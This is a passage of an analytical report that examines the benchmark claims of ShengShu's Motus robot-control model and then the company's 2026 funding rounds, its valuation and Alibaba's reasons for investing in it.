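The main test was a simulation, *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), with 50 tasks for two-armed robots, such as stacking three blocks, hanging up a mug or passing a microphone from one hand to the other. Clean scenes have a tidy table. Randomised scenes vary the clutter, background, lighting, table height and wording of the instruction, with stray objects drawn from a library of 731 and surface textures from a library of about 11,000.

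Bi and colleagues trained every model on the same 27,500 demonstrations, 50 clean and 500 randomised per task, and then ran each task 100 times in each setting. A trial counts only if the robot completes the task. The score is the average over the 50 tasks:

| Model | Clean | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 42.98% | 43.84% |
| X-VLA | 72.80% | 72.84% |
| Motus without stages 1 and 2 | 77.56% | 77.00% |
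| Motus with stage 1 only | 82.26% | 81.86% |
| Motus | 88.66% | 87.02% |

Pi-0.5 is a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, and X-VLA is a newer VLA. Each figure comes from 5,000 trials, so chance could shift it by about half a percentage point either way.

Bi and colleagues reported a 45-point gain over pi-0.5 in randomised scenes. The gap there is 43.2 points, and the reported figure matches the result for clean scenes, where the gap is 45.7 points.

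A much bigger problem is that pi-0.5 did so badly. A month later, *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) introduced a rival model, LingBot-VA, and described the same mix of training demonstrations. There pi-0.5 scored 82.7% in clean scenes and 76.8% in randomised ones, nearly double its earlier results. Motus leads those scores by 6 and 10 points. The individual tasks also suggest that something went wrong in the first comparison. Bi and colleagues' pi-0.5 failed all 200 attempts to lift a pot, whereas the pi-0.5 baseline in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) succeeded in 80% of clean trials after training on clean scenes alone. The smaller lead is therefore more credible. To their credit, Bi and colleagues published their pi-0.5 baseline along with Motus on the Motus Team page of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so anyone can examine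 it.

The randomised test was also easier than the word suggests, because Motus had trained on 25,000 randomised demonstrations and so had seen similar scenes. *PerturBot* (2026) separates this setting from a harder one, in which a model trains only on clean scenes and is then tested on randomised ones. Vidar had been tested in the harder setting, with 20 clean demonstrations per task, and its success rate fell from 60.0% in clean scenes to 14.5% in randomised ones. *DiffWAM* (2026) reports that a later model's success rate was 92.5% with the full training data and 37.4% with clean demonstrations only, both averaged over clean and randomised tests. Bi and colleagues did not report a result for Motus trained only on clean demonstrations.

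*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* found the same limit when it added four kinds of future prediction to pi-0.5 and trained each version on clean scenes. On one task, moving a pill bottle onto a pad, the additions raised the success rate in clean scenes from 39% to between 62% and 75%. In randomised scenes, where the surroundings differed from those in training, the rate was 0% without the additions and at most 3% with them.

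The lower rows of the table come from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. In randomised scenes, stage 1 added about 5 points and stage 2 another 5, but the gains varied by task. Success at picking up two bottles was 17% after stage 1 alone, compared with 68% without pretraining and 90% for the complete Motus. Extra video training without matching action training evidently lowered success on that task. On the microphone handover, the complete Motus succeeded only 63% of the time, compared with 95% for the version without pretraining.

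Part of the 10-point total gain may also come from extra training on RoboTwin data. The simulated demonstrations at level 3 of the pyramid are RoboTwin's own, and there are 27,500 of them, the same number used in the final training. All three versions trained on them in that last stage, but the complete Motus had already trained on them in stages 1 and 2. An ablation that left them out of those two stages would show how much of the gain came from human video and other robots.

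### Real robots

Bi and colleagues also tested Motus on two real two-armed robots, the AC-One and the Agilex-Aloha-2, after training it on 100 demonstrations per task. The tasks included folding a towel, grinding coffee beans and getting water from a dispenser. They scored these tests by partial success rate, which gives credit for completed steps. In the coffee-brewing task, for example, the score reaches 0.2 when the robot picks up the cup, 0.5 when it pours in the grounds, 0.8 when it closes the lid and 1 when it switches the machine on.

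Motus scored 62% at brewing coffee, but it finished the job only twice in ten attempts. In five others it stopped after closing the lid. Partial credit is reasonable for long tasks, since it distinguishes a near miss from a robot that never moves, but a customer who wants coffee would count two cups. Adding up the complete successes in the task-by-task results gives a different picture from the averages:

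| Robot and measure | Motus | pi-0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AC-One, average partial success, nine tasks | 63.22% | 14.79% |
| AC-One, complete successes | 71 of 136 | 15 of 136 |
| Agilex, average partial success, five tasks in the main results | 59.30% | 48.60% |
| Agilex, average partial success, all seven tasks | 61.1% | 57.0% |
| Agilex, complete successes, all seven tasks | 47 of 116 | 44 of 116 |

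Motus was far ahead on the AC-One by either measure, but barely ahead on the Agilex once every task is included. The main results omit two Agilex tasks, which both involve putting a cube on a plate. Motus led 100% to 87.5% when the cube was in its usual area, but trailed 31.25% to 68.75% when the cube was outside the area covered in training. The main results for the AC-One include both tasks, and Motus led on both.

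In the test closest to a new situation, the cube was outside the training area. Motus beat pi-0.5 on one robot and lost to it on the other, but with 16 trials each time, neither result is precise. Most of the other tasks had 10 or 20 trials, too few for a difference of a few points to be meaningful.

Bi and colleagues wrote that Motus outperformed pi-0.5 on all tasks on both robots, but their main results show it slightly behind at putting bread into an oven on the Agilex, 34% to 36%. Motus also scored lower than a version of itself without pretraining at pressing the right key on a keyboard, 82.5% to 100% on the AC-One and 80% to 85% on the Agilex. Pi-0.5 pressed the right key in 14 of 20 attempts on the Agilex and in none of 20 on the AC-One. This suggests that pi-0.5 adapted poorly to the AC-One, which would explain some of Motus's large lead there.

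### Whether Vidu is the foundation

ShengShu has presented Motus as related to Vidu. In April 2026, Dou described both as products of the company's "Foundation World Model" and Motus as "based on its video generation architecture". In July, 刘 (2026) gave the same account in *34亿元！生数科技B+轮融资创纪录*, with Vidu for the digital world and Motus for the physical one.

The Motus paper doesn't support this if it means that Vidu is part of Motus. The video expert is Alibaba's Wan, including its design and trained parameters, and Bi and colleagues said they chose it for its "accessibility and ease of use". The understanding expert is also Alibaba's. The paper lists its authors' affiliations as Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, not ShengShu, although Zhu is the last author. Motus does take a method from the research behind ShengShu, the separate noise levels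 of UniDiffuser, but Zhu's group published it openly in 2023 and anybody could use it.

ShengShu also had a practical reason not to build Motus on Vidu. ShengShu and Tsinghua released Motus with open weights, and doing the same with a Vidu-based model would have made public the parameters of the company's main product.

Vidar is better evidence for ShengShu's claim. Its paper does list ShengShu as an affiliation, and its real-robot tests used Vidu 2.0, which The Robot Report said learned from general video and then from robot video. (The simulated tests used Wan.) But Feng and colleagues also rebuilt both rival methods on Vidu 2.0, so Vidar's lead came from what they added to Vidu. One rival was Vidu 2.0 adapted directly to the new robot, without the 750,000 robot recordings and with a simpler network for inferring actions from the video. It succeeded in 6.7% of trials on new tasks, compared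 with 66.7% for Vidar. They also repeated the real-robot experiments with HunyuanVideo, an open video generator from the Chinese company Tencent, showing that generators other than Vidu can also serve as the starting point for a robot model.

The broader idea that learning from video helps a robot to act has firmer support. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model on top of Wan 2.2, which Alibaba had trained on web video. They then repeated the training with Wan's parameters replaced by random ones, which removed what Wan had learned from the video. Success on LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, fell from 97.65% to 84.40%.

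Yu and colleagues also found that the robot didn't need to generate any video. When they trained the Wan-based model to predict a compact description of future frames instead of the frames themselves, its success rate on RoboTwin was 91.4%, compared with 91.2% before. In a harder version of LIBERO, a model built on a Qwen network for images and text reached 81.14%, and one built on an image generator reached 79.95%. They caution that the two models differ in design as well as pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either, but it does show that a visual generator isn't the only good starting point. Later RoboTwin scores are consistent with this. *Flex-π* (2026) lists a VLA at 93.9%, above Motus, while *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) puts the second version of LingBot-VA at 93.6%. ShengShu's successor to Motus, Motubrain, reached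 95.8% in clean scenes and 96.1% in randomised ones, according to *Motubrain* (2026).

The first LingBot-VA had already overtaken Motus in January 2026, scoring 92.9% in clean scenes and 91.6% in randomised ones. It too started from Wan 2.2 5B, a video generator that any competitor could download. When its developers skipped their own training on robot recordings and trained Wan directly on the RoboTwin tasks, the clean score dropped to 80.6%. Much of the advantage therefore came from robot data and how the developers used it.

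## February to April 2026: two funding rounds in two months

At the start of 2026 ShengShu was selling its video model, Vidu, and giving away its robot model, Motus. It released a new version of Vidu, Q3, in January. Q3 makes clips of up to 16 seconds with matching sound, cuts between shots within a clip, follows camera directions and has characters speak in several languages. The first Vidu could already make 16 seconds of 1080p video in April 2024, so Q3 mainly improved sound and control over the shots. Within about three months of Q3's release, the company had raised roughly 2.6 billion yuan, first to improve and sell Vidu and then to build a general world model.

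### Vidu Q3 and its competitors

ShengShu advertised Q3 by its rank on the video leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis shows people two clips that different models made from the same prompt, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into chess-style ratings. On the usual chess scale, a model rated 20 points higher than another would win about 53% of their comparisons, so models with neighbouring ranks can be nearly tied.

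In February ShengShu said Q3 ranked first in China and second in the world, according to *ShengShu Technology*, Chowdhry's summary of the company's funding announcement. 钟 also reports that it ranked second at launch. But in its April announcement, published in MarTech Series as *ShengShu Launches Vidu Q3 Reference-to-Video with Expanded Visual and Audio Capabilities*, the company said Q3 ranked first in the world at launch. Artificial Analysis ranks text-to-video and image-to-video separately, so both claims could be true. Second place is the safer figure because ShengShu gave it within weeks of the launch, when it had good reason to claim first.

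Neither rank is evidence of how well the model captures physics, because voters pick the clip they prefer and have no film of a real event to compare it with. The matching sound is slightly more relevant, since the model has to place the crash at the moment the cup lands. But it can learn that timing from ordinary film, without any record of what pushed the cup.

Speed matters more for a robot. In December 2025 ShengShu released TurboDiffusion, software that speeds up video generation, and claimed that it could produce a five-second clip in 1.9 seconds on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Motus, by contrast, took 2.9 seconds to produce a plan lasting 1.6 seconds. The figures aren't directly comparable, because resolution, network size and the chip all affect speed, but they suggest that developers can reduce the delay a good deal.

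ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February. It too generates sound along with video, and it accepts images, video and audio as references alongside text, so it competes directly with the reference-to-video feature that ShengShu promotes most. Mo and Kim list Alibaba and Kuaishou as rivals too, along with Google and the startup Runway abroad. They report that ByteDance and Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, had also begun exploring world models.

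By 10 April OpenAI had discontinued Sora, the rival product that ShengShu had compared Vidu to since launching it. According to *阿里雲領投生數科技B輪融資,搶進通用世界模型與實體AI應用*, an article by techsoda1, ShengShu gained ground in some markets by continuing to update Vidu.

The end of Sora was mixed news for ShengShu. OpenAI had presented Sora in 2024 as a step towards simulating the world, which is close to ShengShu's argument for a general world model. Closing the product doesn't refute that idea, but it does show that even a company with far more money than ShengShu can drop a famous video generator. ShengShu was relying on its own video generator to bring in customers while its robot models were still in research.

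### The A+ round

In February ShengShu closed an A+ round of more than 600 million yuan, or about $88 million at the exchange rate that Mo and Kim used in April. Reports differ on who led it. 钟 names only LINK-X Capital, a venture capital firm. Chowdhry says LINK-X led it jointly with Zhongguancun Science City, a state-backed investment company from the part of Beijing where Tsinghua has its campus. Chowdhry is probably right, because that account follows the company's announcement, while 钟's is a single line in a list of rounds compiled six months later. techsoda1 names neither firm and attributes the money to "Qiming Venture Partners and others". Qiming was an existing shareholder that invested again in this round.

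Zhongguancun Science City is a public body, so if it jointly led the round, it probably helped set the price. Other public money came from the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which already held shares, and from an investment arm of C&D, a state-owned group based in Xiamen. Two other existing shareholders, G&O and Guowen Hechuang, also invested more.

The round brought in three strategic investors, companies that invest partly to benefit their own business. Wondershare makes the video-editing program Filmora and could add a video generator to it. Visual China Group licenses photographs and footage, the sort of captioned material that video models train on, although Chowdhry mentions no agreement to share it. TRS sells software for searching and analysing text and data.

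These investors suited ShengShu's stated purpose for the money, which was to keep improving its models and get more creative professionals and businesses to use them. Luo, the chief executive, talked about content production. Zhu, the founder, looked further ahead and said in February that video models "have the potential to evolve into true world models" and to support decisions made by machines.

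On 30 March, 11 days before announcing the Series B, ShengShu changed from a limited liability company to a joint-stock company. Owners of a limited liability company hold percentages of its registered capital, whereas a joint-stock company divides its capital into equal shares, which it can later list on a stock exchange. The change brings in no money and normally leaves each owner's percentage the same. 钟 treats it as preparation for a listing.

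### The terms of the Series B and the investors

ShengShu announced the Series B on the same day as an addition to Vidu Q3, and the headline of the English version was about the product. The announcement in MarTech Series, Mo and Kim, and 刘 all give the sum as 2 billion yuan, while Dou and 钟 give "nearly" 2 billion. The dollar figures don't show which is right, because they are conversions of the full 2 billion. Mo and Kim used a rate of 6.8355 yuan to the dollar to get $292.59 million, and Dou's $293 million is the same number rounded. At that rate, 1.9 billion yuan would be $278 million. Either way, the round was more than three times the size of the one in February.

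The announcement names eight investors and adds "and others":

| Investor | What it is | New or returning |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud (lead) | Alibaba's cloud computing arm | new, though Alibaba's affiliate Ant invested in 2023 |
| China Internet Investment Fund | state investment fund | new |
| TAL Education Group | education company | new |
| Andon Haitang | investment vehicle, apparently of the health-device maker Andon Health | new |
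| Luminous Ventures | venture capital firm | new |
| LINK-X Capital | venture capital firm, a lead of the A+ round | returning |
| Delta Capital | venture capital firm | returning |
| Baidu Ventures | investment firm started by Baidu | returning, first invested in 2023 |

Dou calls the China Internet Investment Fund a "national strategic investment fund". The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's Internet regulator and censor, set it up with the Ministry of Finance in 2017. The fund is best known abroad for its part in "golden shares", stakes of about 1% that give the state much more influence over a company than their size would suggest. An entity it partly owns holds one in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with the right to appoint a director. Buying shares in a funding round is more ordinary, and ShengShu disclosed neither the size of the fund's stake nor any special rights.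 But the fund's investment, after the public money in the A+ round, shows official support for the company. It is weaker evidence about the technology, since a state fund may invest to build up a domestic industry as well as to make a profit.

TAL was one of China's largest tutoring companies until 2021, when the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. It has since moved into learning tablets and other products and trained its own AI model for mathematics. TAL could use generated video in its lessons, and MarTech Series lists education among the industries that Vidu serves through Alibaba Cloud.

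Andon is a less obvious partner. 刘 gives the investor's Chinese name as 九安创投, and 九安 is also the Chinese name of Andon Health, which makes blood-pressure monitors and made large profits selling home Covid tests in the United States. techsoda1 transliterates the name as 安東海棠, which hides the connection. A health-device company has no clear use for Vidu, so the investment looks purely financial.

None of the new investors named in April is known mainly for making robots, so the group lacks a prominent robot manufacturer that could have tested Motus on its own machines before investing. This doesn't count against the robot plan, because Alibaba Cloud can supply computing power, such a plan's largest expense after staff. Dou reports that ShengShu was already working with "several leading embodied AI firms" (embodied AI controls a physical body) on robots for factories, shops and homes, but those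 firms remain unnamed.

Reports also differ slightly on what the three returning investors did. Mo and Kim write that they increased their stakes, while the company announced that they had increased their investment. These are not the same, because new shares dilute existing stakes. An investor with 5% of ShengShu would have had to buy 5% of the new shares, for about 100 million yuan, to stay at 5%. An investor that bought fewer would have increased its investment but ended up with a smaller stake.

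### What ShengShu said it would build

According to Mo and Kim, the general world model is meant to process sensory information to simulate human perception and interaction, and ShengShu sees it as a step towards artificial general intelligence in physical environments. The company contrasted it with large language models, which are trained mainly on text and which it considers limited at modelling physical laws. techsoda1 reports that the planned model should handle sight, sound and touch, and that its eventual uses include self-driving cars and humanoid robots.

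ShengShu divided the plan into two product lines on a common base:

- The World Generation Model (WGM) makes digital content. Vidu belongs here.
- The World Action Model (WAM) is for interaction with the physical world. Motus belongs here.
- The Foundation World Model underlies both.

Zhu described the aim as one architecture that would "connect the full chain from perception to action". ShengShu had not yet achieved this, since Motus ran on Alibaba's Wan and the two products did not share a base. The announcement gave no size, training data or test results for the Foundation World Model. It is also unclear how the model would use touch, since Motus works with camera images, text and arm movements. Mo and Kim also list audio, but the Motus paper describes no network for sound.

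In February Zhu had said that video models could evolve into world models. In April ShengShu listed Vidu under the heading of a world model, although it was still the Q3 model, now with more ways to use reference pictures. Users could combine characters, settings, costumes, props and visual styles in one clip, and choose effects that included particles, lighting and "fluid simulation". In engineering, fluid simulation means calculating how a fluid will move from its properties and the forces on it. In Vidu it is a visual effect, and the announcement includes no measurement of whether the water moves as real water would. Q3 came first in a reference-to-video ranking by SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that tests AI models, but that ranking covers video products. The April announcement does not describe Vidu taking actions as input, which a world model must do.

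The tests of Vidar and Motus were better evidence for the robot plan than this name was, but they don't show that improving Vidu for filmmakers also improves the robot model.

ShengShu gave no budget or timetable for the general world model. In its announcement, it also did not say how much of the 2 billion yuan would go to Vidu and how much to robots, or what result it had to reach before spending the next part.

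According to published figures, Motus's three training stages took about 18,400 hours of chip time. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that comes to about $55,000, so $293 million would pay for the same training about 5,300 times. The comparison leaves out salaries, failed experiments, robots, the collection of demonstrations, and what Alibaba had already spent on training Wan and Qwen. Even with those costs, ShengShu didn't need a round of this size to make another Motus. It would need one to train a much larger model from scratch, record demonstrations on a large scale, or keep a video service running in competition with ByteDance. These uses would imply different levels of commitment to the robot plan, and the announcement is consistent with all of them.

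### The valuation

ShengShu declined to disclose its valuation, according to techsoda1. Two figures circulated anyway. One Chinese press report had the valuation rising from 8 billion to 12 billion yuan, and in August 钟 put the value after the round at more than $2 billion. Whether the two agree depends on whether the 12 billion is pre-money or post-money. The table takes the investment as exactly 2 billion yuan, uses Mo and Kim's exchange rate, and assumes that the 8 billion was ShengShu's value just after the A+ round:

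| | 12 billion yuan is pre-money | 12 billion yuan is post-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new cash | 12 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Value after the new cash | 14 billion yuan ($2.05 billion) | 12 billion yuan ($1.76 billion) |
| Stake sold in the Series B | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Rise in the price per share since February | 50% | 25% |

The pre-money reading matches 钟's figure almost exactly, while the post-money reading differs from it by about $250 million. Exchange rates can't explain that gap, because 12 billion yuan equals $2 billion only at 6 yuan to the dollar, and 钟's own conversion uses about 6.74. The first report most likely gave the value before the investment and 钟 the value after it, but ShengShu confirmed neither figure, so one of them may be wrong.

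The choice also affects how much the share price rose. If 12 billion yuan is post-money, half of the 4 billion yuan increase is the cash investors put in during the April round. If the 8 billion was also the value before the A+ round, that round's 600 million yuan is part of the increase too. Cash then accounts for 2.6 billion of the 4 billion, and the price per share rose by only about 16% between rounds. On the pre-money reading in the table, investors paid 50% more per share in April than in February, with no major new Vidu generation in between.

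If Alibaba Cloud supplied half the money at the higher valuation, it bought about 7% of ShengShu, too little to control the company unless the shares came with special rights.

Even a 50% rise would be weak evidence that investors believed in the general world model. They bought shares in the whole company, including a video business whose revenue, by ShengShu's account, had grown more than tenfold in 2025. An investor who expected that growth to continue could have paid the April price and placed no value on the robots. Outsiders could have worked out how much of the $2 billion was for the world model only if ShengShu had sold shares in a separate robot company or published its revenue.

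## 2023 to 2026: why Alibaba paid for a competitor

Alibaba was already making video generators when its cloud arm led ShengShu's Series B. One of them, HappyHorse, topped a public leaderboard of video models the week of the deal, and another, Wan, was the video network inside Motus. Alibaba therefore did not need ShengShu to get a video model, and it invested in a competitor for the same customers.

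Dou quotes Zhu on what the money was for but quotes nobody from Alibaba, so outsiders have to infer Alibaba's reasons from its filings and other investments. It may have wanted another large computing customer, shares in several video companies in case its own models fell behind, or a position in world models and robotics. All three could be true, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

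### Alibaba's own models and the units that run them

By August 2026 the Wan line had reached Wan2.7-Video, according to *融资密集落地 AI视频大模型竞速商业化* (2026), an article in the state-run business newspaper 经济参考报. In the shareholder letter that opens Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026), dated 20 May, chairman Joe Tsai and chief executive Eddie Wu describe HappyHorse as a model that understands and generates several kinds of data. They also mention HappyOyster, "a real-time interactive generative world model". So Alibaba had its own product called a world model, the term ShengShu was using for its plan.

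Alibaba Cloud invested in ShengShu, but a different unit of Alibaba competes with ShengShu most directly. In March 2026, Alibaba reorganised, putting its AI models and applications under a new division, the Alibaba Token Hub Business Group. The cloud division and the chip designer T-Head formed a separate layer for data centres and chips. Alibaba (2026) reported in its June-quarter results that it had since merged the cloud division and T-Head into one unit and grouped its model labs and AI apps in another.

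The cloud division rents out computers, so it has good reason to see ShengShu as a customer, even if the model labs see it as a competitor. But the division and the labs are not fully separate, because the division also sells access to AI models and everyone involved ultimately works for Wu.

### Moonshot, MiniMax and shares paid for in computing

By 2024, Alibaba had already bought shares in four Chinese start-ups developing rivals to its own Qwen language models: Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai. In February 2024 it led a $1 billion round in Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. A month later it was leading a round of at least $600 million in MiniMax at a slightly higher valuation, according to unnamed sources cited in Zhang (2024), *Alibaba joins Silicon Valley peers like Microsoft in placing big bets*. MiniMax and Moonshot were also competing with each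 other.

Futu's *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*, a republished Financial Times article, puts Alibaba's share of Moonshot's funding round at $800 million. Just under half of that was credit for cloud computing, according to two people familiar with the deal. Microsoft and Amazon had used a similar arrangement, in which the start-up receives cash and agrees to spend it on the investor's servers. Alibaba instead kept that portion in an escrow account, one person said, and could count it as incoming revenue. Alibaba declined to comment.

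To see why an investor might like this, suppose Alibaba buys 1 billion yuan of new shares in a start-up, paying 500 million yuan in cash and the rest in credits for 500 million yuan worth of computing. As the start-up uses the credits to train its models, Alibaba records 500 million yuan of cloud revenue. Alibaba ends up with shares priced at 1 billion yuan in exchange for 500 million yuan in cash plus the cost of providing the computing. That extra cost is mostly electricity if the chips would otherwise have stood idle, but close to the full 500 million yuan if paying customers were waiting for them.

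In early 2024 the cost to Alibaba was probably low. Its cloud revenue had been growing at single-digit rates, and it was trying to earn money from its stock of Nvidia chips before newer ones made them less valuable. The start-ups also had reason to accept compute, because American export controls had made advanced chips scarce in China. One Chinese AI scientist told the Financial Times that "providing compute is actually more valuable than cash".

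By the spring of 2026, cloud revenue from outside customers was growing by 40%, so a chip lent to a start-up was more likely than before to be one that somebody else would have rented. On the other hand, Alibaba had less cash to spare, so it might well have preferred to pay partly in computing. Its operations brought in 76.2 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, down 53%, while its capital spending was 126.1 billion. In August, Chu (2026) reported in *China's AI buildout bolstered by Unitree's IPO, Alibaba's issuance* that Alibaba had since raised $10.2 billion by issuing shares.

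It is unknown whether Alibaba used credits in the ShengShu round. Dou gives the 2 billion yuan as a single sum, with no split between cash and credit. The split matters because ShengShu could use credits to train a model but not to pay salaries or buy robots.

### What the filings document

Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) confirms that it invested about $0.8 billion in Moonshot for about 36% of the company, in preferred stock. The passage does not mention credits, so it does not confirm how Alibaba paid. It also lists no other AI start-up among the year's significant investments, presumably because the MiniMax stake was too small to qualify.

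ShengShu was smaller still. The 2026 report's list of material deals runs to 20 May, 40 days after the Series B announcement, but its only entry is the sale of a local services business in Turkey. Even if Alibaba had supplied the entire 2 billion yuan, the investment would have equalled less than six days of the group's capital spending.

The most useful figures are in a note to the accounts on transactions with related parties. They show how much cloud computing Alibaba sells to companies in which it holds shares:

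| Year to 31 March | Cloud division's revenue | Cloud services sold to investees | Investees' share | Capital spending, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 106.4 billion yuan | 0.98 billion yuan | 0.9% | 32.1 billion yuan |
| 2025 | 118.0 billion yuan | 4.51 billion yuan | 3.8% | 86.0 billion yuan |
| 2026 | 158.1 billion yuan | 9.42 billion yuan | 6.0% | 126.1 billion yuan |

Sales to investees grew almost tenfold in two years and were equivalent to about a sixth of the division's growth. (The division's revenue includes sales to other parts of Alibaba, so investees account for a larger share of its outside business than the table shows.)

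The timing fits the Moonshot deal. The credits of just under $400 million were worth roughly 2.9 billion yuan at the time, three times the total that these investees bought in the year of the investment, so most of the credits can't have counted as revenue that year. If Moonshot used them mainly in the following year, they would explain much of the 3.5 billion yuan rise. But Alibaba doesn't name the customers or separate computing they paid for in cash from computing they received for shares.

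### A buyer for the computing

In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous decade (Fortune, 2025). The promise covers data centres and hardware, not stakes in start-ups. But Alibaba needs customers for those data centres, and a company that trains video models is a promising one. It needs computing for its research and for every clip it sells, so it spends more on computing as its sales grow.

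Alibaba has come close to stating this motive in general terms. It says it approaches some investments in stages, first buying a minority stake, then working with the company commercially, and may later increase its holding or buy the whole business. In July 2026, Rooprai of Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote more directly that Alibaba expects its portfolio companies to use its cloud. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also described an agreement that gives Moonshot about 20,000 Nvidia chips, a key part of the computing behind Kimi.

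An Alibaba spokesperson called the supposed supply of H200 chips to Moonshot "completely groundless". The H200 is one model in Nvidia's Hopper generation, and by Rooprai's account, Bloomberg had described the chips only as Hoppers. The denial therefore leaves open an agreement covering other Hopper chips. Reuters could not confirm the report.

ShengShu is a much smaller customer than Moonshot. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost about $526 million a year, so the entire Series B would pay for less than seven months. If ShengShu spent all 2 billion yuan on Alibaba's cloud over two years, it would add 0.6% to the cloud division's annual revenue and more than a tenth to sales to companies Alibaba has invested in. The second increase is noticeable, but the division hardly needs it.

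Alibaba also does not need to own shares in a company to sell it computing. Vidu was already reaching some customers through Alibaba Cloud. The shares may lead ShengShu to prefer Alibaba over other suppliers, of which it had many, including ByteDance's Volcano Engine, where ShengShu's chief executive used to work. This is the best documented of the possible motives, although none of the documents is about ShengShu.

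### Shares in several video companies

Three months after the Series B, Alibaba bought into two of ShengShu's competitors. One was Kuaishou's video business, Kling, which raised money from technology companies, state funds and entertainment firms. *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong* (Jiang, 2026) reported the stock exchange filing on 3 July. 钟 puts the total at $2.8 billion, while 经济参考报 puts it at nearly $3 billion and calls the round the largest ever for a video model company. Alibaba Cloud invested but wasn't one of the six joint leads, which included Tencent. Baidu also invested.

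The other competitor was PixVerse, a Chinese video start-up. It completed a Series C of 2.98 billion yuan in July, and Alibaba led the final part, the C+ round. Together with the earlier chatbot deals, the pattern looks like this:

| Company | Date | Size of round | Alibaba's part | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | February 2024 | $1 billion | led, about $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
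| MiniMax | March 2024 | at least $600 million | led, sum undisclosed | over $2.5 billion |
| ShengShu | April 2026 | about 2 billion yuan ($293 million) | led, sum undisclosed | over $2 billion, unconfirmed |
| Kling | July 2026 | $2.8 billion to $3 billion | took part, sum undisclosed | up to $18 billion |
| PixVerse | July 2026 | 2.98 billion yuan for the full Series C | led the C+ part, sum undisclosed | not reported |

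Kling appears to be a much bigger business than the other two video companies. Its revenue was more than 650 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, over four times the figure a year earlier. Its annual recurring revenue, normally one month's income from subscriptions and similar sources multiplied by 12, was close to $500 million in March. Investors valued Kling at $18 billion, about 36 times that amount. ShengShu has not published its revenue, but at the same multiple, a company worth $2 billion would have annual recurring revenue of about $56 million.

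ShengShu was valued far below Kling, which gives Alibaba a reason to buy into the smaller company early. A billion yuan would have bought about 7% of ShengShu in April, at the higher of its reported valuations, and 0.8% of Kling in July.

Outsiders can't yet tell which video companies will last. CITIC Securities expects the number to fall to single digits, with three or four leaders that each serve a different part of the market. CITIC co-led Kling's round, so it isn't a neutral forecaster. If its forecast is roughly right, Alibaba's two model lines and three shareholdings give it a fair chance of owning at least part of a survivor.

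Bloomberg reported that Moonshot's Kimi chatbot had overtaken Alibaba's own Qwen on key measures, to the disappointment of some Alibaba employees, although the two had similar resources for training. As a large shareholder in Moonshot, Alibaba still gained something from Kimi's success. In the year to March 2026, Alibaba's gains on shares and other investments came to 66.1 billion yuan, more than the 50.2 billion it earned from its operations.

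Alibaba has not said that it is hedging against its own models. Its stated policy is to invest where a deal complements its existing businesses or drives innovation, which is broad enough to cover almost any deal. Zhang observed of the 2024 deals that Alibaba was keen to back possible leaders even when they didn't fit together. But Alibaba invested in three competing video companies in about four months, which is hard to explain as a judgement that ShengShu's technology was the best. Tencent and Baidu were also making overlapping bets. Tencent develops its own HunyuanVideo, and Baidu's investment firm held shares in ShengShu before Baidu joined the Kling round.

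### A position in world models and robots

According to Digital Today, a Korean technology site, CNBC presented the deal as one of several bets on world models by investors who had come to see the limits of text-based language models. This explanation is the closest to ShengShu's account of the round, but it is CNBC's interpretation of a trend, and the only stated purpose that supports it comes from ShengShu.

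Some of Alibaba's actions are consistent with it. HappyOyster shows that the company was interested in world models, at least the kind that generate scenes for a user to explore. Alibaba also has a use for robots. In 2026 its logistics business, Cainiao, launched ZeeBot, a warehouse robot that climbs to increase storage space and speed up order picking. A general model for controlling robot arms would be valuable to a company that handles so many parcels.

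There is more evidence against robotics as Alibaba's reason for investing. Alibaba lists AI and cloud as one strategic priority and consumption as the other, with no separate mention of robotics. Anyone can download Motus, including Alibaba, and two of the model's three networks were originally Alibaba's work. Shares might give Alibaba an early look at later robot models that ShengShu keeps private, but the companies have announced no such right. Alibaba's next two investments in the field went to companies known for making video for people to watch.

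Alibaba led a round whose declared purpose was a general world model, which is some evidence that it took the plan seriously. But like the other investors, it bought shares in the whole company, including Vidu, so it could have invested without expecting the robot work to succeed.

### Supplier, shareholder and rival

Alibaba now earns money if ShengShu rents its computers, if ShengShu's shares go up, and if customers leave Vidu for HappyHorse. These interests conflict, and with a small stake Alibaba has much more to gain from beating ShengShu than from helping it. If Alibaba owns 7% of ShengShu and HappyHorse takes a customer that would have brought ShengShu 100 yuan of profit, Alibaba's model business gains up to 100 yuan and its shareholding loses 7. With a stake the size of the one it reported in Moonshot, the loss would be 36 yuan. Alibaba would also lose whatever it made on the computing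 behind Vidu for that customer, which reduces its net gain a little.

Alibaba may also learn useful information about ShengShu. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, which is enough to guess when a new model is in training and roughly how large it is. Shareholders usually see accounts that the public does not. A contract could keep both kinds of information from Alibaba's model labs, but ShengShu has disclosed no such terms.

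Start-ups that depend on big internet companies for money also have less power to bargain over cloud prices, according to a person with knowledge of the earlier deals whom the Financial Times quoted. Alibaba makes a general statement in its accounts that it believes all transactions on its platforms are on the terms it would negotiate with similar unrelated parties. ShengShu can't easily check that, or be sure who would get the chips first if it and Alibaba's labs both needed them in the same month.

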